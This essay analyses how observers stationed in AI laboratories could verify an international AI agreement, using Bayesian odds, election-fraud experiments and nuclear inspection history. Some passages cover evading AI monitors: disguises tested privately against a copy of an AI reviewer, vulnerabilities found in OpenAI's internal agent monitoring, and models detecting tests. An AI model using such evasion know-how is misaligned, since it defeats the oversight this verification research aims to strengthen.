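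The value of *q* is probably low, because a laboratory that wanted to cheat would choose projects where safety and capability research overlap most, and because the standards for judging safety work are unsettled. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. If a laboratory declares only that a run "improves robustness", an observer has almost nothing to test. A declaration that names the data, the expected result and the largest acceptable gain in programming ability would be much easier to prove false.

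The formula also overstates the value of repeated reviews, because it counts each one as an independent chance of detection. In practice, a laboratory might use the same cover story for every prohibited job. Suppose the story has a 50 percent chance of fooling every observer and otherwise fools none. The average *q* is still 50 percent, but the chance of detection after 200 reviews falls from 63 to 43 percent, and it cannot exceed 50 percent however many jobs the observers review.

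Observers would then need evidence that doesn't depend on recognizing a false account of the work. Scher's catalog includes having outsiders test the laboratory's models for capability gains that its declared work doesn't explain. Scher cautions that the results can only guide further investigation, partly because models can increasingly detect tests.

Observers can also improve their odds by starting with the jobs that use the most computing power, as AI Frontiers suggests. If prohibited jobs made up 1 percent of all jobs but used 20 percent of the laboratory's chip time, picking jobs in proportion to chip time would effectively raise *k* to 20 percent. Twenty reviews would then have an 88 percent chance of detecting a prohibited job, even with *q* still at 50 percent.

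Checking the biggest jobs can catch large training runs but not small experiments, which produce a good deal of progress. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. Observers who looked only at the biggest jobs could miss a new training method until the laboratory scaled it up, so they would also want to review some jobs at random.

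### When AI agents do the research

Scher expects that by the time an agreement comes into force, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. AI systems at Anthropic had not reached that point in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

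Agents could greatly increase the number of jobs. If the invented laboratory went from 10,000 jobs a month to 100,000 and still ran 100 prohibited ones, *k* would fall to 0.1 percent. With 200 reviews, observers would then have just under a 10 percent chance of detecting a prohibited job, down from 63 percent. They would need 2,000 reviews to bring the chance back to 63 percent.

AI reviewers could read all 100,000 jobs, and even a poor one would help the human observers. Suppose an AI reviewer recognizes only 5 percent of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted ones. It would flag about a thousand jobs, five of them prohibited. That is one in 200, compared with one in a thousand among all jobs. Human observers who reviewed 200 of the flagged jobs, again recognizing misuse half the time, would have a 39 percent chance of detecting it, about four times their chance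 without the AI reviewer.

The shared cover story is a bigger problem with an AI reviewer, because a disguise that fools it once will probably fool it every time. If the host state had a copy of the reviewer, its engineers could test disguises in private until one worked. Companies have trouble with automated monitoring even on their own systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production systems.

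In other ways, agents are easier to watch than people. Software can record every instruction an agent receives and every step it takes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping such logs for a trusted verifier whenever AI systems help develop algorithms. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than similar monitoring of people.

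Conversation, however, would become less useful. An engineer who reads only an agent's summary of a week's experiments might honestly but wrongly tell an observer that the work was robustness research. AI Frontiers' proposed limit on unsupervised work by agents might help by ensuring that someone in the laboratory understands the work well enough to answer questions.

### Votkinsk, Utah and resident inspectors

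The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20. To check that the Soviet Union had stopped making it, the United States kept thirty inspectors at a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They lived next to the plant and checked each departing truck at its gate for SS-20s. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari open *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* with this example of what treaty inspection used to involve.

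The inspectors at Votkinsk could certify with great confidence only that no SS-20 was leaving through the gate they watched. They checked every truck, so they did not rely on a sample. They also had little trouble recognizing a violation, since an SS-20 is large and the treaty banned it whatever the Soviet Union meant to do with it. The inspectors in Utah could give the same kind of assurance about the American plant.

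Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest of the US–Soviet and US–Russian verification systems, including the one for this treaty. The systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, of which there were at most a few. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody detected. The systems also relied on declarations, satellites and visits to other sites, so the inspectors at the factory gates were only partly responsible for their success.

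An AI laboratory has no gate like the one at Votkinsk, because a finished model can leave over a network cable. An observer who inspected the file could not tell whether the laboratory had made it for a permitted purpose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the nerve agent sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector only has to check whether it is present.

An AI observer's daily routine would be closer to that of a resident inspector at an American nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. Scher describes their job as observing daily operations and verifying compliance. They can therefore vouch for how a plant runs as well as what leaves it, but only for the operations they see at that plant.

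Bank examiners are an even closer comparison, since much of their work is reading records and asking what they mean. According to Сизов, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

Both precedents support the claim that a firm can function with permanent inspectors on site. They are weaker evidence that the inspectors would catch a determined cheat. Scher cites the nuclear inspectors as a model for AI auditors but gives no figure for how often they find violations, so the 50 percent recognition rate in the example remains an assumption. An AI observer would also have a harder job than either kind of resident inspector, because nuclear plants and banks answer to the government that sends the inspectors, whereas under a treaty the host government might be organizing the deception.

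### Observers who grow close to the laboratory

An observer who stays for years learns what normal work looks like, which should make unusual work easier to recognize. But the observer also makes friends there, comes to see problems as the staff do, and may start giving the laboratory the benefit of the doubt. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the people it is supposed to oversee. A captured observer might stop recognizing misuse, or recognize it and not report it.

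METR's work at Anthropic shows some of the pressures on observers. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR had taken no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism.

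The pressure can also affect a whole organization. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four new assessors. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good independently. Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The pay gap with industry would make this worse for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to recognize disguised capability research could earn many times more by doing such research, and an observer who hopes to join the industry later has a reason not to offend it. Short postings would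 limit these attachments but waste experience. The international chemical weapons inspectorate caps employment at seven years and already loses expertise as a result.

Observers from a rival state are less exposed to some of this, because their government could forbid them to work for the host's companies. But their government may want to accuse the host for political reasons, and the host can dismiss even a sound finding as propaganda. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss. In the treaties they studied, 95 percent of bilateral agreements had states inspect each other directly, while 47 percent of multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors.

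An observing state could also check its own observers' work. Reviewers who have never met the laboratory's staff could re-examine some of the jobs that the resident observers had cleared. Engineers at home could write disguised test jobs and add them to the observers' review queue without telling them which were fake. The share the observers caught would measure *q*, at least for disguises the engineers could think of, and a fall in that share from year to year would suggest that the observers were getting worse at detecting disguised jobs.

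## Why silence from one laboratory says little about other places

Suppose the observers in the invented host state are very good at their job. Tests with disguised jobs suggest that they would catch 90 percent of on-site misuse within a year. The year passes, and they report no violation. The observing state can now worry much less about that laboratory, but it has hardly any more reason than before to feel safe about the 20,000 chips it suspects are somewhere else. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

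1. Observers see only what happens where they work.
2. The host state chooses where they work.
3. A hidden program elsewhere need not change anything they see there.
4. Observers are therefore almost as likely to find nothing if a hidden program exists as if none does.

Researchers who classify verification measures assume the first premise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by the problem each would solve. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, which the paper lists only as a way to keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules. Its list of ways to find hidden capacity includes satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews, but not resident inspectors. Scher's catalog similarly lists eight mechanisms for covert projects and puts full-time auditors in a separate group, for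 organizations that have declared themselves.

The second premise holds even if a treaty lets the observing state pick which declared laboratories to watch, because the host state decides which laboratories to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if nobody can find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

The third premise is the weakest. A host state will try to give a hidden program its own chips, staff and buildings, but anything the program shares with the declared laboratory could leave traces there. That is why the conclusion includes the word "almost".

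Other nuclear cases besides Iraq support this conclusion. Baker notes that the older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although in each case the state gave up its weapons program or outsiders discovered it before it produced a weapon.

### How far a clean report should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, explained it to American intelligence analysts in the language of betting:

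revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Zlotnick's example uses two boxes of poker chips, one with 60 percent red chips and the other with 40 percent. A gambler draws a red chip from one of them without knowing which box it is. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2 in favor of the mostly red box.

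The observing state's evidence is a clean report, meaning that the observers found no violation. For simplicity, we assume that they never raise a false alarm, so a clean report is certain if there is no violation. If the observers have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, they have a 10 percent chance of missing it and giving a clean report, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

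Suppose the observing state initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of on-site misuse, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. One good year of observation multiplies those odds by 0.1, to 0.025, which lowers the probability to about 2.4 percent.

Now suppose the observing state also starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden program. Such a program would be plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden ones with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the 20,000 chips fall within that range. Suppose also that the observers have a 5 percent chance of noticing the program, because some trace of it might reach their laboratory. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. It lowers the odds of a hidden program from 0.25 to 0.2375, and the probability from 20 percent to about 19.2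 percent.

The table shows how the suspicion that remains depends on the chance of detection.

| Chance that observers detect the violation, if it exists | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Suspicion that remains, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 19.2% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 15.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

In 1967 the CIA tried this method on the evidence available to analysts in 1962 about whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. One item was friction between Havana and Moscow, which made a shipment look a little less likely. Zlotnick reports that the CIA gave it a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.2 and described its diagnostic value as "only slight". A clean report from the declared laboratory is even weaker evidence on whether a hidden program exists, with a ratio of about 1 to 1.05.

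Zlotnick also warned that when there is little evidence, the starting odds largely determine the final ones. An official who thought a hidden program was 60 percent likely before the observers arrived should still think it 59 percent likely after their clean report. A colleague who began at 2 percent should end at 1.9 percent. Both would be reading the report correctly, but they would still disagree about the host state almost as much as before.

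### Why more clean reports add little

Years of clean reports would reduce suspicion of a hidden program only slowly, even if each year brought an independent 5 percent chance of noticing it. At that rate, it would take 45 clean years to lower the suspicion from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, the level that a single clean year achieves for on-site misuse.

Even 45 years is optimistic, because the yearly chances of detection are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the host state carelessly let the hidden program borrow engineers from the declared laboratory, and that the observers would then notice within a year. Otherwise the two places have no connection. The first clean report lowers the estimated probability of a hidden program to 19.2 percent, and later reports leave it there. Doubling the number of observers in the laboratory would not help either, because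 the extra ones would have nothing to notice.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyzed the same problem in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that if one systemic failure can affect every result, even a low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach. Zlotnick's working rule was to combine pieces of evidence so closely related that counting them separately would be double counting. Under that rule, ten clean reports from one laboratory are close to a single piece of evidence about the rest of the country.

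### Declared sites are not a random sample

An observing state can't learn about a country's AI sites from a few laboratories the way a pollster learns about millions of voters from a thousand interviews. The pollster picks people at random, whereas the host state decides which laboratories to declare.

Suppose the host state has 200 buildings that each have enough power for 20,000 chips, and the hidden program occupies one of them. Inspectors who chose 20 buildings at random would have a 10 percent chance of picking the one that houses the program. If the host state chose the 20, the inspectors' chance of finding the program would be close to zero, however thoroughly they searched those buildings.

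Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many sites inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one part of a covert training network. Such an estimate is possible because the inspectors start from a list of candidate buildings that the cheater did not draw up. Visiting only sites chosen by the host would not give the same assurance, however many visits the inspectors made.

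A treaty could have the observing state choose at random which declared laboratories its observers visit. The host could then not steer them toward its most presentable team, and what they found in three laboratories would be a fair guide to the other declared ones. It would not be a guide to hidden sites, because the selection would include only declared laboratories.

### When finding nothing is evidence

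*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan: "An absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The paper gives the example of a survey that finds no sign of life on the surface of Mars. This result does not show that Mars is lifeless, because life could still exist deep underground, where the survey could not detect it.

Sagan's line is too strong as a general rule, however. Someone who searches a whole kitchen for an elephant and finds none has excellent evidence that there isn't one there. Finding nothing is evidence of absence to the extent that the search would have found the thing if it were there, and the likelihood ratio measures that extent.

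*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) works this out for alien probes. Suppose the chance that a region of space contains such objects is 50 percent at the start, and a search covers a share *f* of the region without finding any. The probability that the region contains none is then

1 / (2 − f)

If the probability that a region does not contain an object starts at 50 percent, searching half the region and finding nothing raises that probability to 67 percent, and searching all of it and finding nothing raises it to 100 percent. These figures apply only if the instrument is sharp enough to show an object of the expected size. With a blurrier instrument, the probability stays at 50 percent however much of the region the search covers.

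To find a hidden program, observers must search the place where it is and be able to detect it there. Observers in a declared laboratory are well placed to detect one in that laboratory, since they can read its code and question its engineers, but they cover almost none of the places where a hidden program could be. Fuller access to the same laboratory improves detection there but doesn't extend the search to other places.

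No realistic search of a large country would cover everything either. Daley (2026) writes that "We will not prove the negative" in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements. He would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond. Even by that standard, a 5 percent chance of detection is very low.

### Cheaters can choose where to cheat

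The calculations so far have treated each kind of violation separately. But a host state that decides to cheat can choose which kind to commit, and it knows where the observers are.

Baker and colleagues conclude from this that a verification system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater will exploit that part. There are exceptions, such as when the route least likely to be detected takes so many more resources that the cheater would rather risk another.

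Suppose observers have a 90 percent chance of catching cheating at the declared laboratory and a 5 percent chance of catching it at a hidden site. If a cheating host is equally likely to use either one, the observers would catch it 47.5 percent of the time. That figure depends on half of all cheaters using the laboratory where the observers are stationed. If the cheater moves everything elsewhere, the chance of detection falls to 5 percent.

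Better observers would not make it easier to catch a cheater who avoided the laboratory. If they caught 99 percent of on-site misuse instead of 90 percent, the average chance of catching a cheater who picked a route at random would rise to 52 percent, but for one who avoided the laboratory it would still be 5 percent. A careful cheater would also follow the rules at the declared laboratory, since a small violation there could prompt an investigation of everything else. Observers may therefore find no violations at the laboratory whether or not the host state is cheating elsewhere.

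Two experiments on elections in Ghana show people responding to observers in this way. *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, by Ichino and Schündeln, reports a 2008 experiment on attempts by political parties to pad the voter register. The researchers assigned observers at random, first to constituencies and then to areas within them. In constituencies with observers, the rise in registrations was about one-sixth smaller in the areas they visited than in those they did not. But some of the missing registrations seem to have moved to nearby areas. Party agents could communicate and often carried supporters in vans and buses, so they could use another registration center. Ichino and Schündeln warn that measures of fraud based on observers' reports may be too low for this reason.

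The second experiment, on election day in 2012, was more encouraging. According to Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, researchers randomly placed observers at 30, 50 or 80 percent of the polling stations in a constituency. They measured fraud from objective signs, such as more votes than registered voters, which they could also check at stations without observers. Fraud was about 60 percent less likely at the observed stations. In closely contested districts it also fell at unobserved stations nearby, but in the strongholds of the two main parties much of it moved to those stations instead. According to the researchers' summary, quoted on Blattman's blog, less fraud moved as coverage rose, and none moved at the highest coverage, even in the strongholds.

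Displacement is therefore not inevitable, but the conditions that prevented it in Ghana would be hard to reproduce for AI. The researchers had a complete list of polling stations and could cover 80 percent of them, whereas nobody outside the host government has a complete list of places that might hold a hidden cluster. The parties also learned where the observers would be only when the polls opened, while a host state would know years in advance. A national government on its own territory probably resembles a party in its stronghold more than one in a contested district, since it has the contacts and resources to move the work.

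### Accepting observers as a sign of good faith

A good objection to this calculation is that it starts with a 20 percent suspicion and updates it only on the observers' reports, when the host state's decision to let the observers in is also informative. A government with a secret AI program might be expected to keep foreign experts away from its AI researchers. If so, its consent is evidence of honesty before anyone has inspected anything.

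Consent is also risky, which makes it more credible than a promise. Daley stresses that the access which reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements too, and they never settled on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. States that argue over a difference of four inspections a year would not lightly accept foreigners who stay all year round.

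Bayes' rule also applies to a state's agreement to accept observers. If 90 percent of honest states would accept them, but only 30 percent of states with a hidden program would, the likelihood ratio of acceptance is one-third. Acceptance would then lower a 20 percent probability of a hidden program to 7.7 percent. The host's agreement would reduce suspicion of a hidden program far more than the observers' clean report could.

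A cheater may accept observers as cover. Iraq accepted regular inspections at Tuwaitha while it worked on a bomb in other parts of the same site. There is more experience with observers in elections. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) asks why undemocratic leaders invite foreign election observers even when those observers are likely to catch them cheating. According to the publisher's description, reproduced on the blog Election Updates, the practice began with governments that wanted international support and invited observers to signal their commitment to democracy.

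Inviting election observers became a weaker signal of honesty as the practice spread. In The Daily Universe's *unintentional implications of international election monitoring are concerning* (2012), Hyde explains that countries which did not invite observers came to be labeled non-democratic. Leaders who wanted to avoid the label invited observers, cheated anyway, and got caught. Once refusing observers looks like an admission of cheating, honest and dishonest governments both invite them, so an invitation no longer distinguishes the two.

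If 90 percent of both cheating and honest states would accept observers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 20 percent. If concern for trade secrets reduced the share of honest states that would accept to 60 percent, while 90 percent of cheating states would still accept as cover, acceptance would raise the suspicion to about 27 percent.

Which of these cases is closest to the truth depends mainly on whether accepting observers is worse for a cheating state than for an honest one. It may not be if the observers are confined to declared laboratories. Both states would expose the secrets of those laboratories, and the cheater could limit the damage by moving its most valuable work to the hidden site. The cheater also runs less risk than a dishonest politician who invites election observers, because the politician has to cheat in the election they are watching.

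An offer of broader access would be much more informative. If a host state let inspectors choose which places to visit, including undeclared ones, even an honest host would lose some privacy, but a cheater would have a strong reason to refuse because it would risk exposure. Acceptance would therefore be better evidence of honesty. It is also stronger evidence when a host volunteers for observers and could have refused without penalty than when it accepts them to avoid sanctions. A record of which accepting states later turned out to have cheated would help show how strongly acceptance indicates honesty, but AI agreements have no such record yet.

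An observing state that treats the host's acceptance of observers as a good sign should count it only once. If its analysts arrived at the 20 percent figure after the host agreed, they may already have given the host credit for it.

### Cheating elsewhere costs more

Even if observers only drive cheating out of the declared laboratories, they take away the easiest way to cheat, because the declared sites have most of the chips and many of the best engineers. Scher therefore expects covert groups to want to use the large monitored clusters. A group might develop a method in secret on a few chips of its own and then need far more computing power to train a large model with it.

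In the invented host state, a cheater that could safely borrow 100,000 of the 960,000 declared chips could do three months of the hidden program's work in about 18 days, if the work spread efficiently across them. With observers watching the declared chips, the cheater is limited to 20,000 chips that it must acquire, house and power in secret.

Splitting the hidden cluster across many small sites would make it harder to find but would cost still more. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training across such sites over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, though he does not consider this a substantial barrier.

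With observers in a declared laboratory, some states that would have cheated there may decide that a hidden program is not worth the expense. If a quarter of them gave up, the chance that the host state is cheating would fall from 20 percent to 15 percent, even if the observers detected nothing. The observers' clean report, by comparison, lowers that chance by less than one percentage point.

How many states the extra cost would deter depends on what they can afford. It might well stop a company acting alone or a government with few chips, but a state that already owns 960,000 chips could probably pay for another 20,000 if it thought a secret lead in AI was worth having.

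## Signs of a hidden program that could reach a declared laboratory

The estimate that observers have a 5 percent chance of noticing a hidden program assumes that the program has little to do with the laboratory they watch. But if some of the program's 300 engineers, or its methods, chips or money, come from the declared laboratory, observers who work there every day might notice. In 1992, nuclear inspectors in North Korea discovered undeclared work in roughly this way, from samples they took at a plant the government had shown them.

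### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. That May it told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that officials said they had done this in a single operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

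Plutonium forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Workers then dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The results conflicted with the declared date of the work, fuel used and amount of plutonium.

The date came from radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, one of several forms (isotopes) of plutonium, gradually turns into a different element, americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the count starts again from almost nothing. After *t* years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

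1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium in a plutonium residue shows how long ago the plutonium was separated from spent fuel. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9 percent after two and 14 percent after three. North Korea told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, so the residues they wiped from its equipment in 1992 should all have been about two years old. The wipes instead pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

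The evidence about the fuel came from comparing the plutonium with the waste. Chemical separation does not change an element's mix of isotopes, so plutonium and the traces of it left in the waste should have the same mix if they come from the same rods. At Yongbyon, the share of plutonium-240 differed between the two, which implied that workers had also processed other rods.

The mixture also indicates how long fuel was in the reactor, because plutonium-239 that absorbs another neutron can become plutonium-240. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

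North Korea said the inconsistencies arose because waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and because the IAEA had not properly allowed for variations in irradiation. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it ran the reactor, if accepted, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. The glove-box measurements were much harder to explain away.

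The samples did not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. If the extra material came from an older research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If North Korea had secretly removed many more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, it could have several kilograms. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says the agency could not rule out "grams or kilograms" of additional plutonium.

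### What happened when the inspectors asked to see more

Waste from the undeclared operations might have settled the question. In autumn 1992, other governments told the IAEA about two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building about 150 meters from the separation plant. Early American satellite photographs showed two stories, and trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. Later photographs showed earth piled around the lower story to turn it into a basement. Inspectors had visited the building that September, before they knew this, and had seen an ordinary-looking one-story building under military control.

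When the IAEA team asked to go back and take samples from below the floor, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The team replied that its own analysis had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the sites.

In February 1993 the IAEA's board called access to the sites "essential and urgent". North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still did not open the sites to inspectors.

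North Korea then spoiled another source of evidence when it began to unload its reactor in the spring of 1994. The IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, which would have shown whether the original fuel was still there, but North Korea unloaded the reactor so fast that this became impossible. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. Ten years after the first refusals, the IAEA (2003) still could not say whether North Korea's first declaration was complete.

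This case only partly supports the critic. The samples revealed undeclared work because North Korea had done that work in the plant it later declared. If it had used a second plant in another province, with fuel from a second reactor, samples from the glove boxes at Yongbyon would have matched the declaration. The inspectors also had evidence that was very hard to fake, because nobody can change the rate at which plutonium decays, whereas an AI laboratory's staff can edit its logs.

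The samples did give the IAEA grounds to demand access without relying on foreign intelligence. Observers in an AI laboratory could provide similar grounds if the agreement let the observing state demand visits to suspect sites. They would only need to find a discrepancy that the host state could not explain, not prove that a hidden program existed.

### A silence in the physics journals

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion from a lack of published research. He had helped discover a new form of nuclear fission two years earlier. When he tried to catch up on the subject, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. The New York Review of Books notes that he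 was right about the Americans.

Flyorov could recognize the silence as strange because he knew how busy the field had been. He also had to consider an innocent explanation, that American physicists had moved to other war work, as most Soviet nuclear physicists had in 1941, when Soviet research in the field stopped. The timing counted against that explanation. Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the institute where Flyorov worked, date the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

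The silence was weak evidence of how far anyone had got. Flyorov also suspected the Germans, but he later joined a Soviet mission to Germany that found the German project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The Soviet Union also had better evidence than his inference, because by October 1941 its intelligence services held the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter.

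Flyorov's method of inferring secret research from missing publications would work badly under an AI agreement like the one Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose. Their agreement would ban the publication of prohibited research, so papers on it would stop appearing whether or not anybody was cheating. A host state that knew of the method could also have its hidden researchers keep publishing on harmless subjects. Observers would probably learn more from where the researchers were.

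### Experts who leave or are often away

An observer who works in a laboratory can notice possible signs of a hidden program that a staff list would not show. A specialist in very large training runs might be away every second week, or at her desk but unable to describe what she did last month. Several people from the same team might resign in one spring and give vague accounts of their new jobs.

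To judge this, observers would need a list of the staff and their specialties from before the agreement, along with records of leave, normal turnover and where former staff went. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a host has identified its relevant employees honestly, for example by comparing publication records and social media, and by testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require. As a precedent for following experts after they leave, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

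Most absences would be innocent. People fall ill, have children, do military service, start companies, or take on secret defense work that the agreement permits. Some researchers would leave because they disliked having foreign inspectors read their messages. A ban on capability research would also force many to change jobs at about the same time. Departures would therefore be hardest to interpret in the first year of an agreement, which might also be the best time for a cheating state to recruit.

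Suppose a suspicious cluster of departures occurs in 30 percent of years when there is a hidden program and in 20 percent of years when there is none. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an observer who put the chance of a hidden program at 20 percent would raise it to about 27 percent after seeing such a cluster, which would justify some questions but not an accusation.

### How many people a hidden program needs

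A large hidden team is more likely than a small one to draw on the declared laboratory. The credits developers publish with their models give a rough idea of team size. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini models, and Scher and colleagues did the same for several other models.

| Model | Developer | People credited | Core contributors, where listed |
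|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 | 712 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 1,135 | |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 | 222 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 | |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 | |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 | |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 | |

These figures are for models released between 2023 and 2025, and they are not strictly comparable. Companies define a contributor differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out Microsoft's staff. Counts vary even for the same model. For example, Scher and colleagues give 559 authors for Llama 3. The lists probably also omit many people who would know about a secret project, such as those who built the data center.

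Scher and colleagues estimate from lists like these that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 technical staff. They add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly believed to be critical to progress. An observing state could learn several hundred names and notice if a dozen of them dropped out of sight. But a hidden program that only scaled up known methods might not need the people who invent new ones. It could recruit competent engineers whom nobody was tracking.

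AI is also reducing the number of people needed. METR estimated that by the autumn of 2026 AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, though the work still needed people. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken every check that relies on people. They think that even if AI replaced all the engineers, a program would still need some people, including leaders, overseers of the AI systems and staff to maintain the data centers. Most of them could be people who have never worked in a safety laboratory.

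Suppose the invented host state's declared laboratory employs 500 of the country's 10,000 skilled people and normally loses about 50 a year. A hidden program that recruited 300 skilled people regardless of where they worked would take about 15 from the laboratory. Chance typically moves the yearly number of departures by about seven, so the observers might notice 65 instead of 50. If AI agents let the program manage with 60 people, it would take about three from the laboratory, too few to stand out unless they all had the same rare skill. The host could also avoid this risk by recruiting only people who work elsewhere.

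Research can leave even fewer traces than training. Barnett's study suggests that many innovations need fewer chips than people could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but they concede that a smaller one might involve only a few researchers and common hardware.

As AI agents replace engineers, a host state has fewer people to hide but no less hardware. Having fewer staff to track is less of a problem for finding the program in the example, which needs 20,000 chips to train a large model and would also have to run its agents on chips. An observing state would therefore do better to shift its effort from tracking staff to tracking chips.

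### Methods nobody can trace

Suppose an engineer at the declared laboratory proposes a change to the training code that cuts computation by a third, and it works the first time. New methods usually come after failed runs, abandoned code and arguments among colleagues about what went wrong. If there is no such history, someone may have developed the method at another site.

Observers could investigate where the engineer's idea came from only if they had the laboratory's past experiments and code and knew the field well enough to recognize what was new. Even then, she might have brought the idea from a previous employer, read it in an obscure paper or got it from an AI model. She might also have tested it on a few chips of her own, which is quite plausible given Barnett's figures.

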